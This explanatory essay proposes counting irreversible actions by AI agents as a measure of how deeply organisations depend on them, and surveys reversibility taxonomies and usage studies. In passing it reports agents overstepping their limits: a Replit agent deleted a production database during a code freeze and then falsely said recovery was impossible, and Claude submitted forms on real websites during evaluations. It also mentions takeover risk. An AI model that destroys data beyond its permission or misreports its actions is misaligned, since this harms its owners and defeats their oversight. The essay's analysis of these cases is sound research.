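# Counting irreversible actions by AI agents as a measure of integration depth

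## What would a count of irreversible actions tell us?

Counting irreversible actions is a proposed way to measure how deeply organisations, and whole societies, have built AI agents into their work. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending an email or moving money, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. An action is irreversible when the people responsible for the agent can neither restore the earlier state nor make up for the effect with an acceptable amount of money or effort. Researchers already report such actions to describe risk, but using them to measure integration is so far only a proposal.

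### One complaint, four tool calls

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses a practical definition: an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. Such a system runs in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the model as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating these steps until it finishes the task or needs a person.

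A tool is a function that the model can call from inside the loop, and a tool call is one request to one tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server is a program that offers agents a set of tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 public MCP tools by their direct effect: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent.

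Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken, and the shop's agent handles the complaint in four tool calls.

The agent first reads the order, which adds text to its context but changes nothing in the shop's records. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents carry out tasks, calls the agent's context and beliefs its epistemic state. An operator can always roll this state back by cutting the text. The paper calls everything the agent has changed outside itself the world state, which an operator can roll back only sometimes.

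The agent then saves a draft reply in the shop's mail system. This changes the world state, but the action is restorable because anyone can delete the draft and return the mailbox to exactly how it was.

Next it issues a refund of £40. If the refund is a mistake, the shop can ask for the money back or charge the customer again. That still leaves fees and some awkwardness, but the harm is limited. The action is compensable, at least while the customer cooperates.

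Last, the agent sends the email. The shop can send a correction, but it cannot take back the first message, and if that message promised a replacement, the customer has the promise in writing. Anthropic also uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and its study put irreversible actions at 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled.

The shop's settings might list all four tools as "allowed" without showing these differences. Waghmare and Sufi point out in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake.

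A model's provider counts tool calls, rather than the complaints a manager cares about, mostly because tool calls are what it can see. Anthropic has thousands of business customers who build agents in their own ways, and it has no reliable way to link their separate requests into sessions. Individual calls look much the same everywhere, so it classified those. As a result, the kettle incident becomes four separate lines in a sample, and nobody looking at the line for the email can tell how the agent arrived at it.

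### Why the chance to undo matters

People who worry about advanced AI have a particular reason to care about reversibility, because they have more than one chance to get a deployment right while they can undo their mistakes. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that any project is far more tractable with many tries than with one. An engineer whose toaster has a flaw can build another. A programmer can change a line and run the program again, and would accomplish far less with only one attempt.

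Yudkowsky's first example is Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had foreseen this kind of trouble and built the lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including any that might have repaired the damage.

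The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more careful about what follows for AI. His *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) ties the phrase "first critical try" to the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Nobody would learn from a failure at that point, but people still learn from failures they survive and from lower-stakes settings that resemble the dangerous one closely enough, which is how the moon landing worked the first time. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects "a lot" of learning about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the question was always whether people will learn enough. The two camps disagree about how well lessons carry over from mistakes people survive to the one they might not, which gives both a reason to want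 plenty of survivable mistakes.

A wrong email about a kettle is far from a critical try, because the shop will learn from it and do better next time. Most irreversible actions likewise use up one chance and leave the others intact. They bear on the larger worry because they accumulate. Carlsmith finds it plausible that in a world with many superintelligent agents, broadly integrated into crucial economic and military functions, a growing share of power would in some sense run "via" those agents. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously will want to know how far the integration has gone.

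### Integration depth

Integration depth here means how far work depends on agents, so that stopping them or correcting their mistakes becomes difficult. If the shop's staff use its agent only to suggest wording, switching it off tomorrow would mean a little more typing. If the agent has closed nine in ten complaints for the past year, and the staff who used to do that have moved to other jobs, complaints would pile up, and the shop would still have to honour whatever the agent had promised in its name.

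Integration depth has no agreed definition or measure. Even the share of firms that use AI at all is hard to measure, because it depends on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the measured adoption rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

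There are several competing schemes for describing integration depth. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) distinguishes between AI use, AI integration and agentic transformation. An organisation uses AI if it applies AI tools in at least one function, and integrates AI if its recurring workflows have AI inside them. Agentic transformation begins only when software agents, robots or executable protocols help prepare, execute or check the work, with an audit trail and a human who can override them. The paper concludes that the available global statistics support the claim that use and integration are spreading, but do not by themselves prove that firms have been completely transformed.

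Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, objects that a usage dashboard cannot distinguish an employee who tries an assistant twice a week from one whose work it has restructured. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant, for example, counts anyone who has performed one intentional action in 28 days as active. Young cites figures from ActivTrak, a workforce-monitoring firm, that suggest such counts can hide large differences in use: 82% of AI users keep using the tools from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% reach the point of using them consistently in their workflows. Young proposes a five-stage scale computed from usage logs. It has so far worked on synthetic populations, and Young says the thresholds still need to be checked against real outcomes.

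The nearest thing to a direct score comes from the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)*, set out to quantify how deeply organisations have integrated AI into their work, and multiply six factors for each user:

IAI = T × F × R × V × C × A

IAI is the raw score, the Intelligence Adoption Index. T is a running total of tokens, the units of text a model produces, in which older tokens count for less and repeated prompts count for little. F is how often the person brings the AI distinct tasks, R is whether they have done so lately, V is how senior they are, C is how complex the tasks are, and A is how much the AI does without intervention. No factor measures whether anyone could reverse what the AI did. The score reflects the reach of a decision mainly through V, which depends on job title. In the illustrative calibration,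 an individual contributor gets 1.0 and a top executive 7.0. With the other factors equal, a clerk whose agent pays ten thousand invoices would score a seventh of what a chief executive scores for having an agent summarise them. That seems backwards if the aim is to find where an organisation depends on its agents.

### The proposal

The case for counting irreversible actions starts from the fact that user numbers show whether people use AI, but not how much they entrust to it. In the US, self-reported use of generative AI for work or personal purposes reached 62% in May 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* That figure counts someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as someone who handed the accounts over to AI.

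Running time is more informative. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works for a median of about 45 seconds between a human message and its next stop. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. But an agent can read files for 45 minutes without changing anything. And as Anthropic notes, a more capable model may do the same work faster, so running time can fall even as people delegate more work.

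In the shop example, the agent drafts replies in January and a member of staff presses "send". In June the shop lets the agent send them itself. The same people use it for about the same number of hours, so both of the usual measures barely change. But the number of irreversible actions the agent takes rises from zero to one per complaint, which shows an important change in the shop that the other two measures miss.

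Irreversible actions normally require trust, because someone has to give the agent access to a real mail server or bank account and let it act without a layer that holds changes back for review. An organisation that is only trying agents out has good reason to avoid this, since it will be responsible for the mistakes. Sometimes nobody made that decision, and an agent destroyed something its owners never meant it to touch, but even then the event shows what access the agent had.

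The other property is persistence. If the shop cancels its agent, its customers will still have their emails and its suppliers will still have their money. Other people make plans around these effects. Irreversible actions therefore show that somebody has trusted agents to make lasting changes, whereas user numbers and running time show only that agents are in use. Persistence directly affects how hard it is to correct agents' mistakes, which is one part of integration depth. It is less closely related to how hard it is to stop the agents. Whether a higher count means deeper integration remains open, since careful engineering can keep even a heavily used agent's actions reversible.

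There may be a smaller advantage too. Rajah and colleagues worry that people will inflate a token-based score by submitting the same long prompt again and again, and they discount repetition for that reason. Faking a payment costs money. (Faking an email, unfortunately, costs almost nothing.)

### Count, share and stakes

The count, the irreversible share and the stakes are easy to confuse. The count is the number of irreversible actions agents took in a period or trial. The irreversible share is that number divided by the total number of actions they took. The stakes are how much harm an action would do if it were wrong.

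If the shop's agent handles 1,000 complaints as described above, it makes 4,000 tool calls, of which 1,000, or 25%, are irreversible emails. If the shop then has the agent look up twenty more records before each reply, the agent makes 24,000 calls and the irreversible share drops to about 4%, though customers receive as many emails as before. A low share can therefore mean that agents take few irreversible actions or that they read a lot first. The count isn't affected by the extra reading, but it doubles when the shop's business doubles, even if the shop relies on its agent no more than before.

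Neither quantity measures the stakes of an action. A tool call adds one to the count whether it deletes a single scratch file or a directory holding years of work. The Viking update, which ended the mission, was also one action.

Researchers have had to rate stakes separately. Anthropic asked Claude to score the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4 and autonomous cryptocurrency trading 2.2, though the first only reads data and the second moves money. Anthropic treats these scores as useful for comparing actions, not as absolute measurements. Stein matched each tool to an occupation, then used a US government survey in which workers report how their decisions usually affect other people and their employer. This method rates the job a tool supports rather than what an agent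 did with the tool on a particular day.

Messages, payments, deletions and changes to production systems (the live software that customers depend on) matter most for the count. Agents already do all of these. Anthropic's sample includes agents that send meeting reminders, trade cryptocurrency and deploy fixes to production web applications, although the company cannot tell whether the trades went through. Stein cites cases of working agents deleting live databases by mistake, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

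Sending a message, making a payment, deleting data and changing a production system are not always irreversible. A company with a good backup can restore a deleted database, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment. A message becomes irreversible once somebody has read it, a payment when whoever holds the money will not return it, and a deletion when no copy of the file exists. Engineers can often restore the old version of a production system within minutes, but customers may already have placed orders, or lost them, while the faulty version was running.

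## When is an agent's action irreversible?

Whether anyone can undo an agent's action depends on the details of the action, the systems around it, and who is trying to undo it. The name of the tool the agent used is rarely enough to determine this. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, ran into this problem years before language models were given tools such as email.

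### Counting the futures an action closes off

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises the definition used in classical planning, a branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of steps towards a goal. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it, and irreversible otherwise. This definition is clear, but it allows no degrees, so breaking a vase and burning down a house both count simply as irreversible.

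*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) proposes a way to stop agents from causing needless damage. A flat ban on irreversible actions would not work, because an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. The method instead subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty should be large enough that an agent crossing a room walks around a vase instead of breaking it to save a few steps, but small enough that an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs.

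The penalty depends on how much of the future the agent has closed off. They call the measure relative reachability:

d(c; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(c; x), 0)

Here c is the current state of the world, b is a baseline state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and N is the number of possible states. R(b; x) is how easily the agent can get from b to a state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if there is no way to get there. The formula averages how much harder each possible state is to reach from c than from b, counting a state as 0 if it has become easier to reach.

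Suppose a shop has an order list, a price list and no backup, and its agent can delete files but not recreate them. There are four possible states: both files exist, only the order list does, only the price list does, or neither does. For simplicity, let R be 1 if the agent can reach a state and 0 if it cannot. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it deletes the order list, it can no longer reach the two states that contain that list, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it deletes both files, it can no longer reach three of the four states, and the penalty is 0.75. If the agent could restore files from a backup, it could still reach every state, and the penalty for the same deletions would be 0.

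A cruder penalty would only check whether the agent can return to the baseline. Without a backup, the penalty would be 1 after the first deletion and stay at 1 after the second, so an agent that had broken one of a hundred vases would have no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the two penalties in gridworlds, which are small simulated grids. In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Even the push to the right can't be fully undone, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box when it pushes it back. The cruder penalty was therefore the same for both routes, so the agent took the shorter one and pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

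The choice of baseline also affected the agent's behavior. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, who eats it, an irreversible change. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline for relative reachability, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Using a world in which the agent had never acted as the baseline solved this problem but caused another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected the reward and then, under several versions of the penalty, put the vase back to be smashed, because it would have broken without the agent. The researchers avoided both problems by comparing each step with doing nothing for that step alone. Irreversible changes that would have happened without the agent, such as the sushi being eaten, do not belong in a count of its irreversible actions.

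The exact calculation requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is not feasible to compute beyond gridworlds. It also treats all states alike. In a shop with a hundred files and no backup, deleting one file scores 0.5 and deleting all hundred scores just under 1, but the owner would not consider losing one file about half as bad as losing them all. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value.

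Later researchers looked for substitutes that are easier to compute. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) rewarded the agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) proposed learning reversibility from the order of events, because if two events always occur in the same order, something irreversible probably lies between them. *Learning to Undo* (2025) put the agent back a step whenever an action turned out much worse than expected, which cut falls by over 99.8% in a toy world with a cliff. Going back a step is always possible in a simulation but impossible on a real mail server.

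### Four classes or five

Nobody can list every state a business might be in, so researchers who study language model agents sort the agents' actions into classes by hand.

*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four classes. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, leaves the world unchanged. A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, deleting a file undoes creating it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a follow-up action can leave the world in an acceptable state, as when an agent cancels a ticket and pays the fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or if it would cost too much. The term "idempotent" is confusing here because in computing it normally describes an action that has the same effect whether you do it once or twice, which includes deleting a file, even though that changes the world.

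Waghmare and Sufi use five classes:

- R0, no effect: nothing outside the agent changes.
- R1, restorable: the agent's owner can put back exactly what was there before.
- R2, compensable: a known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent, at a limited cost that the owner can know in advance.
- R3, hard to recover: recovery takes a person, an outside process or an open-ended amount of effort. Changes to access rights and passwords belong here.
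- R4, irreversible: the action discloses something, destroys something for good, or has some other effect that nobody can recall or compensate.

If an action has several effects, its class is that of the worst one. A tool call that the classifier does not recognise is classed as R4 until someone shows that it belongs in a lower class.

For R1, Waghmare and Sufi require that a full record of the earlier state exists, that whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

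Suppose the shop's agent changes the delivery address on an order by mistake. If the system overwrote the old address and kept no copy, the shop has no record from which to restore it. If the old address is in an audit log but only the software supplier can edit a confirmed order, the shop can't restore the address itself. If the courier has already loaded the parcel, the shop can quickly correct its database, but that won't stop the kettle from going to the wrong town.

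Under the condition about authority, the same action can be restorable for one person but not for another. For example, a manager may be able to reopen a confirmed order when a staff member cannot. An action counts as restorable here if the people responsible for the agent can reverse it between them, even if only the manager has the authority to do so.

The two schemes disagree about email. *Revisable by Design* lists a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi always rate deliberately sending content to an outsider as R4, even if someone can later delete the stored message. The schemes' different purposes explain most of the disagreement. *Revisable by Design* is about users who change their minds halfway through a task, and a correction may well be enough for the task to continue as they now want. Waghmare and Sufi want to decide what an agent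 may do without asking, so it matters that a customer cannot forget what the email disclosed.

A third scheme, from *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026), falls between the other two. It sorts the actions of agents at banks and similar firms into twelve classes, largely by how reversible they are, and grades messages to outsiders as "hard to reverse".

| Action | *Revisable by Design* | Waghmare and Sufi | Hsu and colleagues |
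|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a record | Idempotent | R0 | Not applicable |
| Emailing a customer | Compensable | R4 | Hard to reverse |
| Making a payment that settles | Irreversible | Depends on the remedy available | Irreversible |
| Deleting the only copy of a file | Irreversible | R4 | No separate class |
| Releasing software to production | No example | Depends on the effects | Irreversible |

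The schemes disagree about two of the four tool calls in the kettle complaint, the refund and the email. *Revisable by Design* counts the refund as irreversible once it settles, but not the email. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme counts the email as irreversible, while the refund is probably R2 or R3, depending on how easily the shop can get the money back. Both schemes give an irreversible share of 25%, but for different actions. Hsu and colleagues' scheme gives 25% or 50%, depending on whether "hard to reverse" counts as irreversible.

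### Messages

Many actions are reversible only for a while. Kang and colleagues account for this with a reversibility score from 0 to 1. If an action can be undone only under some condition, such as an open cancellation window, it keeps its score while the condition is met and drops to 0 afterward. A compensable action loses part of its score, depending on what the remedy costs. A series of actions gets the score of its least reversible step, so one irreversible action gives the whole series a score of 0.

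Email has the shortest cancellation window. According to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, a user can set it to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. During that period, sending an email meets all three conditions for exact restoration: the text still exists, the sender can cancel alone, and no outsider has seen it. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* tells the university's users that there is no other way to recall a message after that period.

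Gmail's "Undo" button gives a sender up to thirty seconds to cancel a message, which helps a person who spots a typing error just after pressing "send". It helps much less when an agent answers complaints overnight with nobody watching, unless another program checks each message before the time runs out. An agent that sends mail through a programming interface may have no chance to cancel at all.

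Microsoft's mail service can recall messages sent longer ago, but for a long time it could do so only within one organisation. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* describes a system that tries for up to 24 hours to delete the message from recipients' mailboxes. By default, it deletes even messages that people have already read, but it cannot delete copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand. So if the shop's agent sends the wrong price list to the shop's own staff, the shop can probably recall it, although somebody may already have quoted a price from it.

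In July 2026 Microsoft announced in *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) that recall would also work between organisations, starting in mid-August. The feature is off by default, and the recipient's administrator must first switch it on and add the sender's organisation to a list of trusted ones. The shop could therefore send the same email to two suppliers and be able to recall it from only one, because of a setting that neither the shop nor its agent controls. The two emails would look identical in a log of the agent's tool calls.

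Deleting the message also does not erase what the recipient remembers. If the email contained another customer's address, recalling it removes the text but does not undo the disclosure.

### Payments

Suppose the shop's agent orders 200 replacement kettles and pays by company card. Until the payment goes through, the supplier can usually cancel it. After that, the shop may be able to request a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller. The shop usually has months to do this, though the deadline depends on the card network and the reason for the dispute.

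However, the shop can't count on a chargeback to reverse the payment. It has a good case if the kettles never arrive. If they arrive on time and the agent ordered 180 too many, the bank has little reason to intervene, and the shop will have to ask the supplier to take back the extras. The shop can start either process, but the bank or the supplier decides the outcome. The payment is therefore R3 at best in Waghmare and Sufi's terms, unless the supplier has already promised to accept returns.

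Whether a payment can be reversed also depends on which party the agent acts for. When a customer pays a shop by card, the customer can dispute the charge but the shop cannot. Two agents may therefore call the same payment service, one to pay and the other to collect, and only the paying agent's owner can dispute the charge.

The payer has much less recourse once a bank transfer has settled. The payer's bank can ask for the money back, but it often needs the recipient's agreement. With a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin, the payer can usually ask only the recipient, because no bank or card network can reverse a confirmed transfer. If the agent got the address wrong, the shop may not know who the recipient is. Hsu and colleagues similarly classify a trade as partially reversible while its cancellation window is open, and the release of a wire transfer as irreversible.

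### Deletions

Whether a deletion is irreversible depends mostly on what someone did before it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to make no changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

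Anyone who relied on the agent's own account would have wrongly classified that action as irreversible. Agents can also mistake an irreversible action for a reversible one. In another case Vanlightly describes, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each "move" deleted a file. Moving a file is normally easy to undo. Waghmare and Sufi's classes describe what a call does if it succeeds as requested, so they would miss this kind of accident, as would a count based on tool names.

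Backups also expire after a period that each organisation sets for itself. If the shop keeps nightly backups for 30 days and its agent deletes an old supplier contract, the shop can restore the contract until the last backup containing it expires. On day 31, the deletion becomes irreversible. Nightly backups also miss any file that the agent creates and deletes between two backups, such as one created at noon and deleted at two, so the agent can permanently destroy up to a day's new work.

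### Software releases

A software release can be easy or very hard to undo, often depending on what it does to the database. Suppose the shop's agent releases a new version of the website that changes only the wording of the returns page. If the wording is wrong, an engineer can restore the old version without repairing anything else, though a few customers will have read the wrong terms and the shop may have to honour them.

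Suppose the release also merges two database columns, "house number" and "street", into a single "address" column. The old version of the website expects two columns, so putting it back will break the checkout. Splitting the column again may work for "12 High Street" and fail for "Flat 3, The Old Mill". Restoring the whole database from before the release brings both columns back but loses every order that customers have placed since. Waghmare and Sufi saw a small version of this in a test database, where removing a table that an agent had created also erased a row that someone had added later.

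Engineers can avoid much of the trouble by keeping the old columns until they are sure of the new version. They can then undo a release as long as the old columns exist and stay up to date. Hsu and colleagues still class every deployment to production as irreversible. This rule makes sense for a bank deciding what an agent may do unsupervised, but it would inflate a count of irreversible actions at any company whose engineers routinely undo releases.

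### One closed tab, several outcomes

Waghmare and Sufi tested how much the setting matters for one of the simplest actions an agent can take in a browser, closing a tab. They typed a draft into a web form, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. They kept the action the same but varied how the page saved the text, which browser they used (Chromium, Firefox or Safari) and how they tried to recover the draft.

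| How the page saved the draft | Opening the address again, any browser | Reopening the tab, Chromium or Firefox | Reopening the tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (plain text box) | Nothing | Full text | Nothing |
| In temporary storage for the browser session | Nothing | Full text | Nothing |
| In the browser's local storage, at every edit | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| In local storage, after the first edit only | First edit only | Full text | First edit only |
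| Not at all (rich-text editor) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

After closing a tab with a draft in a plain text box, a person could recover the text in Chromium and Firefox, but only if they knew to reopen the tab instead of typing the address again. Neither method recovered the text in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor, which has buttons for bold and italics, was lost every time. A draft saved at every edit was also lost when the researchers restarted Chromium or Firefox with a separate user profile.

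The test shows that no single class fits "close tab". Waghmare and Sufi's registry, which assigns a class to each of several hundred MCP tools, lists it as R3, but R0 would be closer for a tab with no unsaved text. The test does not show that Safari is worse at recovery in general, because Waghmare and Sufi controlled Safari through its ordinary windows and menus and the other two browsers through automation software. They also tried only these recovery routes, so "nothing" means that the text did not reappear, not that a specialist could never have recovered it.

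### How far judgments differ

If the right class for a tool depends on so much that its name leaves out, people will label it differently. Waghmare and Sufi provide some evidence of how much labels differ. Sufi reviewed 150 tools from the registry with AI assistance and classified 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry's label, 67 were higher (harder to undo), and 6 were lower.

These ratings can't show that the registry is right about half the time, because neither the registry nor Sufi's ratings can serve as the correct answers. Both were produced with AI assistance, and the registry is still a draft. Sufi helped make the registry, so is not an independent judge, and approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. At least one suggestion was wrong. It put a browser search tool in R0 and overlooked an option that writes the results to a file. There was no second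 reviewer, so nobody knows whether another person would have agreed with Sufi or with the registry.

The choice of tools also affects the figure. The sample included every tool that the registry places in R1 or R2, the classes where the two sets of labels agreed least often. Most of the registry is R0, so a proportional sample would probably have produced more matches.

The labels mostly agreed at the ends of the scale, where Sufi kept 28 of the 34 tools in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4. But Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools in R1. A tool belongs in R1 only if all three conditions for exact restoration hold, and a registry label cannot guarantee any of them. The label may rest on the assumption that the owner has a copy and that no outsider was looking, while a more cautious reviewer assumes the opposite. Waghmare and Sufi trace many of the differences to such assumptions.

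The boundary around R4 matters most for a count of irreversible actions. The registry puts 34 of the 148 tools in R4, while Sufi's ratings put 65 there. Two analysts could therefore get very different totals from the same log by using different labels. Comparisons between years need a fixed set of labels, because otherwise a more cautious reviewer would make it look as if people were entrusting more to their agents.

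## How often do agents take irreversible actions today?

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. The estimate covers only calls made by its own models in late 2025 and early 2026. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute studied tools from many developers, but had to count downloads instead of actions. Stein's figures show that developers increasingly install tools that let agents change things, but not how often agents use those tools or whether anyone could undo the results.

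### A million tool calls

Anthropic's two main sources of data on agents are Claude Code, where it can follow a session from start to finish, and its public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The 0.8% figure comes from the API, which covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work.

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from this traffic. Claude could use the customer's instructions to the agent and the conversation up to the call. It classified about 8,000 calls (0.8%) as irreversible. It also classified 80% of all the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions, and 73% as having a human in the loop in some way.

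The sample is large enough that sampling error is small. If Anthropic drew another million calls from the same traffic and classified them the same way, the irreversible share would probably change by less than 0.03 percentage points. The main uncertainty is what Claude counted as irreversible and how well it could judge.

Anthropic's main text explains "irreversible" only with the example of an email to a customer, and leaves the precise definitions to an appendix. The example matches how Waghmare and Sufi classify email, but it doesn't show how Claude should have labelled a refund or a software release.

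For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not read the calls, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. Labelling errors matter a lot for such a rare category, since mislabelling four reversible calls in every thousand as irreversible would account for half of the 0.8%.

### Whose calls are in the sample

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

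Anthropic sampled calls, not agents or tasks, so agents that make many calls count for more in the result. Suppose a coding agent makes 196 calls to fix one bug, all of them restorable, while the shop's agent settles the kettle complaint in four calls, one of which, the email, is irreversible. Only 1 of the 200 calls, or 0.5%, is irreversible, but the share is 25% for the shop's agent, and one of the two tasks ended in an irreversible action. Anthropic acknowledges that long coding sessions with repeated file edits are over-represented.

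The published figures put a rough ceiling on the average share of irreversible actions outside software engineering. If none of the software calls were irreversible, the other half of the sample would contain all 8,000 irreversible actions, and about 1.6% of the calls in that half would be irreversible. Some kinds of agent could still be far above that average. An agent whose job is to send meeting reminders, for example, would probably have a higher share than one that mostly reads data to check whether computer systems are healthy.

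Both examples come from Anthropic's sample and scored high for autonomy, meaning the agents seemed to work with little human direction. On a scale from 1 to 10, the health checks averaged 8.0 and the meeting reminders 7.6. The reminders scored only 1.7 for risk. Nobody can unsend a reminder once a colleague has read it, but a mistaken one rarely does much harm.

### Tests, hidden backups and absent humans

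Some of the calls in the sample probably had no real-world effect. Developers test agents with invented customers and pretend money, and Anthropic cannot separate those tests from ordinary use. In one of the riskiest groups of calls, with an average risk score of 6.0, agents hid code in software to steal access keys. Anthropic expects that many calls in its riskiest groups were security evaluations.

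If a test agent emails an invented customer, Claude may well label the call irreversible even though nobody receives the email. This inflates the count of irreversible actions. It also inflates their share if tests contain a higher proportion of such actions than ordinary work does, but the sample isn't enough to tell whether they do.

Leaving out everything labelled "test" could instead miss actions that reached outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several ways in which Claude affected or reached real systems when it should not have. In one category, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

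Anthropic also has a limited view of what its customers' software does with a tool call. A shop's system might hold every email until a member of staff approves it, so an email that looks sent is only a draft. A deletion that looks permanent may be reversible because the shop makes a backup every night. An action that looks harmless may also be irreversible, for instance if an agent "tidies up" a folder and deletes the only copy of a contract.

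The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled an action as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. For example, an agent that screens users' messages handles text written by people who are not supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

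People were also less involved in harder work. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Even when a person has to approve each action, the check may be weak, since users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

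These percentages cover all calls together, so they give little information about who supervised the irreversible ones. At least 27% of calls had no human in the loop, more than thirty times the share that were irreversible. People could have approved every irreversible action in the sample, or none of them, and the percentages would be the same.

### What developers install

Stein instead studied the tools available to agents. Stein searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that were not really servers or did not clearly describe their tools. The remaining 19,388 servers offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024, when MCP was released, and February 2026.

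A Claude model then sorted them into perception, reasoning and action tools.

| Type | Examples | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching the internet, querying a database | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Calculating, running a simulation, planning a task | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Editing a file, clicking in a browser, sending a payment | 36.0% | 64.8% |

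Human experts who labelled samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time. The "action" type is very broad and includes logging in to a website and running code in a sandbox, as well as phoning somebody or moving a robotic arm.

To estimate use, Stein collected monthly download figures from npm and PyPI, two public registries from which programmers install software. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% for servers published by registered companies. The main cause was the growing popularity of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

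Download counts measure installations rather than the actions agents take. One download can represent a developer who tries a payment tool once or a company whose agent uses it to make ten thousand payments. A system that sets up a fresh virtual machine for every job may download the same server each time. Remote servers and connectors built into chatbots often need no download, so most of their use is missing from the counts.

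Stein also had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. A server with nine tools for reading and one for deleting therefore counts as 90% perception, even if agents only use it to delete. Browser tools are hard to classify too, because an agent can use the same click to open an article or place an order.

The trend also depends heavily on a few popular servers. On npm, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so mislabeling one of them could noticeably change the result. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect tools developers are trying out rather than tools companies use every day. They are better evidence of developers' demand for agents that can act than of how much those agents do.

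### The stakes of a tool

Stein used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks, to score each tool's stakes. The model matched each tool to one of 18,796 tasks, first choosing among 12 broad fields and then narrowing the choice in two more steps. The tool received the score of the occupation that includes that task. These scores run from 0 to 100 and come from workers' survey answers about the effects of their decisions. Stein called scores below 50 low-stakes, scores from 50 to 75 medium-stakes and higher scores high-stakes.

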